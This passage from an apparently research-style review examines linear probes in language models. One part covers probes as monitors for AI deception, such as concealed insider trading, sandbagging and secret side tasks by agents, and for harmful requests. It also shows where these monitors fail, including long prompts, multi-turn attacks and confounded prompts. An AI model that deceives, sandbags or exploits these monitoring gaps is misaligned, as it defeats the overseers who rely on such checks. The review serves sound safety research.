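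Finally, the labels measure different things. Marks and Tegmark restrict truth to factual statements and exclude the correctness of answers to questions. The 2024 comparison counts both, while ProbeDrift's labels measure whether a model's own output agrees with a reference. Even within ProbeDrift, AlignScore measures something different for a summary than for a two-word answer. When a probe is fitted on summaries and tested on short answers, both the meaning of the label and the hidden states change, so we can't tell from its low score how much of the failure comes from each.

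## Probes as monitors: deception, harmful requests and new model versions

Developers fit a probe before they deploy it as a monitor, so nearly all the data it scores is data they haven't seen. They also rarely have labelled examples of the behaviour they most want to catch. To detect a model lying for its own ends, for instance, they have to fit the probe on other data, such as text in which researchers told the model to lie.

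### Learning deception from instructions

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, took this approach with Llama-3.3-70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. For each training pair, the Apollo researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply after two different system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then fit a logistic regression that uses the hidden states at the reply's tokens to predict which prompt came before it.

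The probe uses no hidden states from the system prompt, whose wording gives away the label, or from the last five tokens of the reply. A reply that stops at "The blue whale is the" could still end truthfully or falsely, so the hidden states for the truthful and false versions should differ in what the model intends to say rather than in the text so far. They may also differ simply because the network computes them from all the earlier text, including the instruction.

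The researchers tested the probe on scenarios where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests. They also report that the probe picked up spurious correlations and sometimes flagged completely honest replies. In follow-up work, Parrack and colleagues found that such probes often flag fiction writing and role-play.

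Natarajan and colleagues then applied the same recipe to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets of that model's own responses. The mean AUROC was 0.689. The table shows four of the ten datasets, along with the best result from 23 narrower prompt pairs, each written for one kind of deception or as a control.

| Test data | Original prompt pair | Best specific pair |
|---|---|---|
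| A game in which the model must convince someone of a lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberately poor test performance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Pressure to contradict known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Probes refitted on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The hidden states therefore separated the classes almost perfectly, and most of the original probe's shortfall came from mismatch. But the refitted probes may rely partly on quirks of each dataset, so a good general deception probe might not reach 0.993.

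The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in AUROC across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer and 2.5 percent for the choice of factual statements. The low figure for layers comes from only three layers, so it doesn't conflict with the large layer effects in ProbeDrift. The best single wording, chosen on separate validation examples, had a mean AUROC of 0.721. Choosing the best specific pair for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but that choice used the test results.

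Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and fit a probe for it. That seems sensible, although even with the best-matched instructions, probes did much worse than the refitted ones. Their results don't contradict the original AUROCs, because they used a different model and different responses. The probes that Yoo and Skapars fitted on role-play in another small model also did badly on deliberate underperformance.

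### Prompts that give away the label

A test can exaggerate transfer if its true and false replies follow different prompts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined this on Llama-3.3-70B, the model in the original study. They had it answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 personas that reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They define a lie as an answer that contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says.

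The probe fitted on honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.862 when each answer followed the prompt that produced it. But in that test, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same persona prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438. The AUROC of a second probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, fitted on role-play scenarios, fell from 0.941 to 0.819.

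The shared prompt removes one clue the probe could use but introduces others. The false answer is now the one the model would give in that context, while the true answer comes from outside the model and disobeys the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore tested obedience separately. In one example, the prompt asks for the answer to an addition problem in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The instruction-based probe scored 0.170, so it usually rated wrong answers that followed the prompt as more honest than correct answers that didn't. Its training pairs may explain this, because the inserted statements were true and therefore fitted the honest instruction but conflicted with the deceptive one.

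To fix this, they added training examples in which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. A logistic regression fitted on these, together with plain and negated facts, scored 0.976 with the shared persona prompt. It also scored 1.000 on the obedience test, which is less surprising because they designed the training data to break that correlation. Other correlations probably remain. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe that relies on asking the model whether it lied scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for confounders, but 0.171 with the shared persona prompt.

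Perfect transfer between topics can have the same weakness. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) collected honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A logistic regression fitted on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two.

However, every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A classifier that only recognised the invitation would also score 1.000 on every subject. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect the prompt template instead of deception. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, as one would expect if an easily detected feature of the prompt separated the classes.

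In a related experiment, Nyoma also padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, but this controls for length, not wording. A better test would fit the probe on the fiction game and apply it to lies and honest answers from another setting, such as a bluffing game. Nyoma leaves the single-model version of this test to future work. In a different experiment, probes transferred to other model families averaged 0.933, and 0.821 when the way of eliciting lies also changed, so some of the signal survives a change of template, though the score is no longer perfect.

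### Training on more varied text

*Telling FIBS* reports more favourable results on transfer from artificial text to a model's own behaviour. Its training set contains 163,016 transcripts, half of them honest and half deceptive, from 28 sources. For most of the models studied, other systems or people wrote all of these transcripts. A deceptive reply contradicts something stated earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the label doesn't depend on which model reads it.

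Much of the dataset consists of existing conversations with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer and the reply to the added question can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. A probe therefore can't succeed by detecting the word "yes" or an earlier lie in the conversation.

The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to pursue another one. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. The step's score was the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks. The best monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976.

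More data improved the probes throughout the range tested, from 3,000 to about 153,000 transcripts. On most of the larger models, averaged linear probes from several layers scored within 0.05 of more complex probes, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 and the two best probes scored 0.98.

The secret instructions can't fully explain these results, because the negative examples include steps from the same runs before the agent began its secret task. But on BashArena, the researchers needed a more specific question, about "a hidden side task", because long runs otherwise produced false positives. Developers of a real monitor may not know which question to ask. The researchers also set their detection thresholds on the test data, so the detection rates don't show how a threshold fixed in advance would perform.

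The probes also detected some lies that the models had not been instructed to tell. Chinese-developed models often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and all four kinds of probe detected these answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. On eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, the most complex probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" did about as well, at 0.913.

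### Long prompts and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so the shift is of a different kind. The probes were trained mostly on short prompts. In deployment, a harmful request might sit among several code repositories in a prompt of up to a million tokens, or emerge gradually over several turns.

Averaging fails on long prompts because the many harmless tokens outweigh the few harmful ones. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 10 and the other 899,900 tokens score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score solves this problem but causes more false alarms on longer prompts, which have more chances to contain a stray high score. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the probe flags 0.1 percent of harmless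 1,000-token prompts and 59 percent of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

Kramár and colleagues' results show both problems. The table gives the percentage of attacks each classifier missed and the percentage of harmless inputs it flagged. The harmless conversations were about cybersecurity and resembled attacks.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
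|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Attention within a sliding window | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

An attention probe still spreads its weights over the whole prompt. The sliding-window version averages over only ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. Though trained without long prompts, it handled them almost as well as an attention probe trained on them. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because the hidden states no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

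The sliding-window probe helped less with conversations, where it still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks. Only 41 of the 3,175 examples in the listed training mixture were such attacks. An attack that emerges over several turns also may not contain any ten-token stretch that looks harmful. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

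Linear probes may be somewhat better than the first two rows suggest. On a set of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. But better training wouldn't stop the average from diluting a short request in a long prompt.

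### A new model behind the same probe

A monitor's data distribution also changes when its developers replace the language model, even if users send the same prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a distilled version. The distilled version was made by training the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

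The fitting data came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos calls the difference between the mean hidden states of unsafe and safe prompts the safety direction. It rotated by 31 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models, but the frozen probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out XSTest prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on another benchmark, OR-Bench.

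A large rotation and a small change in AUROC are compatible because the probe's score, $w \cdot h + b$, depends only on the component of the hidden state along $w$. Suppose both classes are round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1, and $w$ has length 1. If $\delta'$ is the difference between the class means in the successor and $\theta$ is its angle to $w$, the frozen probe's AUROC is

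$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta'}{\sqrt 2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert \delta' \rVert \cos\theta}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

For a two-dimensional example, let the base model's class difference be (2, 0), so that $w = (1, 0)$.

| Model | Class difference | Angle to $w$ | Frozen probe's AUROC | Refitted probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, 0) | 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Successor with the same separation | (1.64, 1.15) | 35° | 0.88 | 0.92 |
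| Successor with an added difference | (2, 1.4) | 35° | 0.92 | 0.96 |

In the second row, rotation reduces the component along $w$ only to cos 35°, or 0.82, of its original length. In the third row, the successor keeps the old difference and adds a new one perpendicular to it. The direction rotates by the same angle, but the frozen probe does exactly as well as before. Only a refitted probe can use the added difference.

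The real successors seem to combine the two cases. For the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, the angle was 35 degrees. The frozen probe scored 0.908 on the base model and 0.897 on the successor, while a probe refitted on the successor scored 0.930. The formula would predict 0.886 for the frozen probe if rotation were the only source of mismatch. In all eight successors, the refitted probe scored higher on XSTest than the frozen probe had on the base model, so the classes had become slightly easier to separate.

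The comparison with the base model therefore understates the mismatch. Compared with refitted probes, the frozen ones lost a still modest 0.006 to 0.033 on XSTest and up to about 0.06 on OR-Bench. The formula is only a rough guide, since real classes aren't spherically distributed and a logistic regression's weights may not point along the difference between the means. In the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the available separation on XSTest, while the angles alone would predict 82 to 86 percent.

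Tsatsos also measured 38 directions based on labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated them about as much as the safety direction, so the safety direction's rotation isn't evidence that distillation specifically changed how the model represents harm. Measuring the angle of rotation is also a poor substitute for testing the probe on the new model.

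A probe's AUROC can stay stable while its false alarm rate changes. OR-Bench includes requests that sound harmful but that its moderation labels as safe. At the default threshold, a predicted probability of 0.5, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of these requests on the base models and 38 to 68 percent on the distilled ones. Shire and Kim found the same problem after model updates, and recalibrating on the new model can correct it.

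### Thresholds and rare harmful requests

Thresholds can also fail when only the prompts change. Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19 to 34 percent of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. Lowering the thresholds would catch more of them but would also flag more harmless requests, which far outnumber harmful ones in deployment.

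Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90 percent of harmful requests while flagging 1 percent of harmless ones. A million requests contain 100 harmful ones, of which the probe catches 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests are harmful, the probe catches a share $r$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

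$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Even if the probe caught every harmful request, this share would be only about 1 percent, because $f$ is 100 times as large as $\pi$. A better threshold can't fully solve the problem. The next table assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread and an AUROC of 0.995.

| Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | True alarms per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are real |
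|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 46 | 100 | 31% |
| 0.001% | 26% | 26 | 10 | 72% |

All four rows describe the same probe. If its operators wanted most alarms to be real, the probe would miss about three quarters of the harmful requests. Correcting the bias for the lower frequency of harm would make the predicted probabilities more accurate, but it wouldn't change how the probe ranks requests, so the results in the four rows wouldn't improve.

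The change is just as large when measured in bits. On balanced data, a yes-or-no alarm with the rates in the first row provides 0.72 bits about whether a request is harmful. When one request in 10,000 is harmful, the label's entropy is only 0.0015 bits, and the alarm provides 0.0006 bits. That is still 37 percent of the entropy, but most of it comes from further lowering the estimated probability that an unflagged request is harmful.

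Real score distributions can be less favourable than Gaussian ones. *AgentDecept* reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false claims in agents' reports. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 18.9 percent of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 56.8 percent when the threshold flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, and all of them at 5 percent. These percentages are rough because there were so few deceptive runs.

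That study reports its false-positive rate per turn but its detection rate per run, and the benchmark's runs average 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 15 percent of honest 16-turn runs would trigger at least one. False alarms on neighbouring turns are probably correlated, which would lower the per-run rate, but it could still be substantial.

Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged none of 812 harmless long prompts, but this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.37 percent. In traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful, that rate would produce about 37 false alarms for every harmful request. Confirming a rate of 0.01 percent requires tens of thousands of harmless examples that resemble the traffic the monitor will screen.

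A probe with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter. In the first row of the table, a slower and more accurate classifier would need to check about 10,000 requests instead of a million. Kramár and colleagues used a variant in which they accepted the probe's confident decisions, whether harmful or harmless, and sent uncertain cases to a language model. One combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The second classifier can remove false alarms, but it can't catch harmful requests that the probe confidently classifies as harmless, because those aren't sent to it.

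## Whether the model itself uses what a probe can read

A monitor can work well even if the language model doesn't use the information the probe reads, but an explanation of the model's behaviour has to show that the model uses it. When researchers write that a model "represents" a concept, they may mean that an outside reader can recover it from the hidden states, that the model's later layers could read it there, or that the model's output depends on it. Usable information for an arbitrary family of probes supports only the first of these claims.

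A small network shows how a probe can read a label that the model doesn't use. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, where $h_2$ equals the label (1 or −1) and $h_1$ is independent of it, and the output layer computes the score $2h_1$. A linear probe extracts the full bit from $h_2$. The output layer also computes a weighted sum, so it could read the label with different weights, but its weight on $h_2$ is zero, so changing $h_2$ never changes the output. Something similar can happen in real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that hidden states can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never read.

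### Probes shaped like the network's own components

The usual argument for linear probes is that a network's output layer is linear. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) extends this argument to the inside of the transformer, the architecture of most language models. Attention moves information between token positions through fixed matrices. Suppose such a matrix reads a concept through the weighted sum $w \cdot h$. If two contexts require the same value of this sum, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. The concept therefore has to appear along the same direction in every context, so a linear probe can find it.

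The theorem assumes that a linear component reads the concept, so it doesn't establish which concepts a transformer reads linearly. A transformer also passes its hidden states through small nonlinear networks between attention steps. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small neural network in place of the linear output layer. In some runs, the model was about 95 percent accurate, while a linear probe on the same hidden states was about 20 percent accurate (chance is about 1 percent). Low linear usable information is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded.

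In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel and colleagues propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that would read the concept. For the output layer, this gives a linear probe. For an attention head, the component that decides how much each word draws on every other word, it gives something else. A head multiplies the hidden states $r_i$ and $r_j$ of two words by matrices $K$ and $Q$, and turns the results into weights:

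$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top (Q r_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}.$$

Their probe uses these weights to predict a sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probe gives each tree a probability proportional to the product of the weights along its links. The experimenters trained new matrices $K$ and $Q$ for the probe and left the language model unchanged.

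An English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree on average. The probe extracted up to 28.0 of those bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but far fewer from an untrained model. Forcing the probe's key and query matrices, $K$ and $Q$, to be equal, as in some earlier syntax probes, lowered the best English result to 23 bits. A probe whose form differs from that of a model component can therefore underestimate how much information that component could extract.

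But the probe's family contains every possible setting of $K$ and $Q$, while each of BERT's heads has only one. When Pimentel and colleagues built the trees using the weights from BERT's heads, no head came close to reproducing the syntax. They leave open whether BERT uses syntax in its attention, since several heads could process it jointly. A head could also use syntactic information without its weights resembling a syntax tree.

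The output layer can also fail to use information that a probe can read. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe on final-layer hidden states from trials where the model had picked the wrong answer out of roughly 50 candidates. In one setting, the probe identified the right answer 73.9 percent of the time. A linear output layer with different weights could have done the same.

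### Grammatical number in BERT

Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept by changing its hidden states and observing the output. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues combined this test with measurements of usable information. They hid the verb in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go", since the correct verb form depends on the subject being singular. They then used INLP to erase grammatical number from one word's hidden state at one layer and let the rest of the network run as usual.

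At all 12 layers of BERT, a linear probe could read almost perfectly whether a noun was singular or plural. Erasing this information from the noun made BERT's verb choices worse only up to layer 8, so in the last layers the choice of verb no longer depended on information that the probe could still read at the noun.

At the position of the hidden verb, usable information about grammatical number rose from zero at the input to almost its maximum by the middle layers. Erasing it at that position harmed performance only after layer 9. When it was erased earlier, later layers could presumably recover the number from the noun or other words. A model can therefore depend on a concept even if erasing it at one layer changes nothing.

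Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT uses different directions for the number of nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from the noun, or the noun directions from the hidden verb, did no harm. This control shows that deleting a few directions doesn't by itself ruin the task. A single linear probe fitted on nouns and verbs together could still read the number of both almost perfectly. Erasing the directions it found had an effect at the noun but little at the hidden verb, so a probe can read a concept along a direction that the model doesn't rely on at that position.

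Most of the information seems to travel from the noun to the verb through other words in the sentence. Blocking the verb's direct attention to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10 percent, while blocking every word's attention to the noun lowered it by up to about 40 percent.

The erasure test comes from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which found a property that was easy to read but apparently unused. A linear probe on BERT's hidden states detected the starts of phrases with 85.1 percent accuracy, against 59.3 percent for always guessing the most common label. When BERT could see the word it was predicting, erasing this property just before the word-prediction layer changed its prediction accuracy from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. When the word was hidden, erasing the property lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, compared with 57.5 percent after erasing the same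 number of random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that whether a model uses a property can depend on the inputs, just as usable information does.

A probe's weights can also mix features that affect the output with features that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model judged statements under instructions to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

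Removing features that appear on both lists changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that appear only on the probe's list changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. This comparison favors the shared features, because the second list ranks features by their influence on the answer. The effect on the probe's score is more informative, because removing the probe-only features shifted the score about five times as much as removing the shared ones but changed fewer answers.

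### Erasing part of speech at every layer

Later layers can restore a concept that an experimenter erases at one layer, so a stronger test erases it at every layer. Belrose and colleagues do this in *LEACE* with a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser at the first layer, apply it, pass the edited hidden states to the next layer, and fit a new eraser there. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes the distribution of hidden states in later layers.

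They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. As one control, they erased random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The table shows the log loss in bits per byte for four of the models. SAL is an earlier erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The last column is the loss from predicting tokens by their frequency alone.

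| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part-of-speech information harmed the models a lot, while random erasure had little effect. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that an experiment using only SAL would have overestimated the effect.

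LEACE probably also overestimates how much the model relies on the concept. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use those frequencies, so the edits must also have caused confident mistakes in later layers. The rise in loss therefore doesn't measure that reliance in bits. The random control is also mild, because a few random directions out of thousands usually contain little information of any kind. A fairer comparison would be to erase another label that a probe can read and that has as many classes.

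The choice of erasure method can change where the model seems to use a concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, LEACE did the most damage at layer 11 and INLP at layer 6. INLP had removed far more dimensions, so the damage from LEACE is easier to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information. Probes, by contrast, predict part of speech best from earlier layers.

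### Tone of voice

Peng and Nuchged compared their estimates of usable information about a speaker's tone with how much of that information the audio-language models used. They had chosen linear probes to match the form of the models' output layer. To measure use, they asked each model to classify the tone from a transcript alone, from the recording, and from a transcript with the tone stated in words. The share expressed is the improvement from hearing the recording divided by the improvement from reading the stated tone.

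| Task | Model | Usable information (bits) | Share expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question or statement (maximum 1 bit) | Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.32 | 36% |
| | Phi-4 | 0.41 | 31% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.23 | 30% |
| | DeSTA2.5 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Four acted emotions (maximum 2 bits) | Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.56 | 48% |
| | Phi-4 | 0.93 | 23% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.75 | 92% |

DeSTA2.5 is the clearest case of a model not expressing information that a probe can read. Its hidden states separated questions from statements perfectly, yet it answered "statement" for every recording. Peng and Nuchged classify seven of eleven combinations of model and dataset as underuse, including this one, but in the other six the recording did improve the answers. Stating the tone in writing doesn't give a true ceiling, since a model may give written cues more weight than sound.

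They then edited the hidden state at the position where the model gives its answer. Adding a multiple of the difference between the two class means moved the odds of the answers in the predicted direction in all 18 combinations they tested. With a large enough edit, Qwen2.5-Omni went from labelling 36.6 percent of angry recordings as angry to labelling all of them as angry, though the edits also flipped the labels of some recordings of the opposite class. Swapping in the hidden state from a matched recording with the opposite tone also had the expected effect, so the result doesn't depend on artificially large edits.

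The word "ignored" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. The models' later layers respond to these directions, even in DeSTA2.5, although its response on questions was the weakest of the 18. One possible explanation is that tone shifts DeSTA2.5's odds slightly, but never enough to overcome a strong bias toward "statement".

### From hidden states to logits

Whether the output depends on a concept also depends on what counts as the output. A language model's output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the answer comes from the highest-scoring tokens. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, and requested a one-word reply. They then used linear probes to predict other facts about the image from the hidden states and from the logits. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B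 on computer-generated scenes:

| What the probe reads | Object's colour | Object's shape | Object's size | Mean error in number of background objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 85% | 100% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits ("yes" and "no") | 14% | 37% | 56% | 1.78 |
| About 35 logits | 84% | 87% | 73% | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many logits | 85% | 100% | 87% | 0.84 |

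The two logits that decide the answer contain little about the object beyond whether it is present. A few dozen logits contain much more, including properties not mentioned in the question. Some companies show users the 20 highest logits for each reply. When Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated this restriction, a probe could still identify the colour up to 48 percent of the time.

A little algebra explains why so much survives. The logits are $z = Wh$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $W$ has one row per token. Vocabularies are much larger than hidden states, so $W$ normally has full column rank. Any weighted sum of the hidden state is then also a weighted sum of the logits,

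$$w \cdot h = (w^\top W^{+})\, z,$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. Everything a linear probe can read from the final hidden state is still there in the full set of logits, and it disappears only when we keep a few of them. It would therefore be nearly empty to say that a model "uses" a concept because its full output distribution contains it. The claim has content only for a particular output, such as the answer to a question.

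### Objections to erasure

Erasing a concept can make a model seem to depend on it more than it does, because the erasure can also remove correlated concepts. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe can appear to detect a concept that is absent from the hidden states if a correlated feature is present. An eraser built from such a probe removes the correlated feature instead.

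Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give a simple example. Suppose a language has two verbs, "walk", which is always plural, and "go", which is always singular, and 30 percent of verbs are plural. The choice of verb then reveals all 0.88 bits of information about grammatical number. Even if an experimenter deletes exactly the direction the model uses for number, the rest of the hidden state still reveals the number. An eraser that removes all information about number must also remove the choice of verb, which will harm the model's predictions whether or not it ever used number.

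To break the correlation, they combine the number component of one hidden state with the remainder of another, chosen independently. They can then measure how much the remainder alone still affects the number of the next word. By this measure, LEACE removed 76 to 78 percent of the information about verb number in Llama 2 and GPT-2, but only 57 percent of the information about grammatical gender in a French model. They could also control the number of the verb the models produced by replacing the erased component, but this failed for French gender.

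As a different check, Elazar and colleagues give the model back the erased label and retrain its final layer. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags had lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, and restoring them raised it to 97.3 percent. The tags are thus enough to repair the damage, but retraining clearly helped too, so the eraser may still have removed other information.

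Linear erasure can also understate dependence, because it leaves nonlinear traces of the concept. In the *MANCE* experiments, small neural networks often recovered a concept after LEACE, and a transformer's later layers are nonlinear too. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reply that earlier demonstrations trained a model to recover the erased concept, whereas the question is whether the existing model already uses what is left. This is a good answer when erasure has a large effect, because any remaining traces evidently weren't enough to preserve the behaviour, but when erasure has no effect, the model may still be using them.

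Canby and colleagues suggest changing a concept's value, for example from singular to plural, instead of deleting the concept. In tests on BERT, such edits were more reliable at every layer than the two deletion methods they tried, INLP and RLACE. They measured how fully each edit changed the intended property and how little it changed another one, and no method did well on both measures at all layers. However, they took both measurements by applying probes fitted on unedited hidden states to edited ones. The edits shift the distribution of hidden states, so some of the apparent failures may come from the frozen probes instead of the edits.
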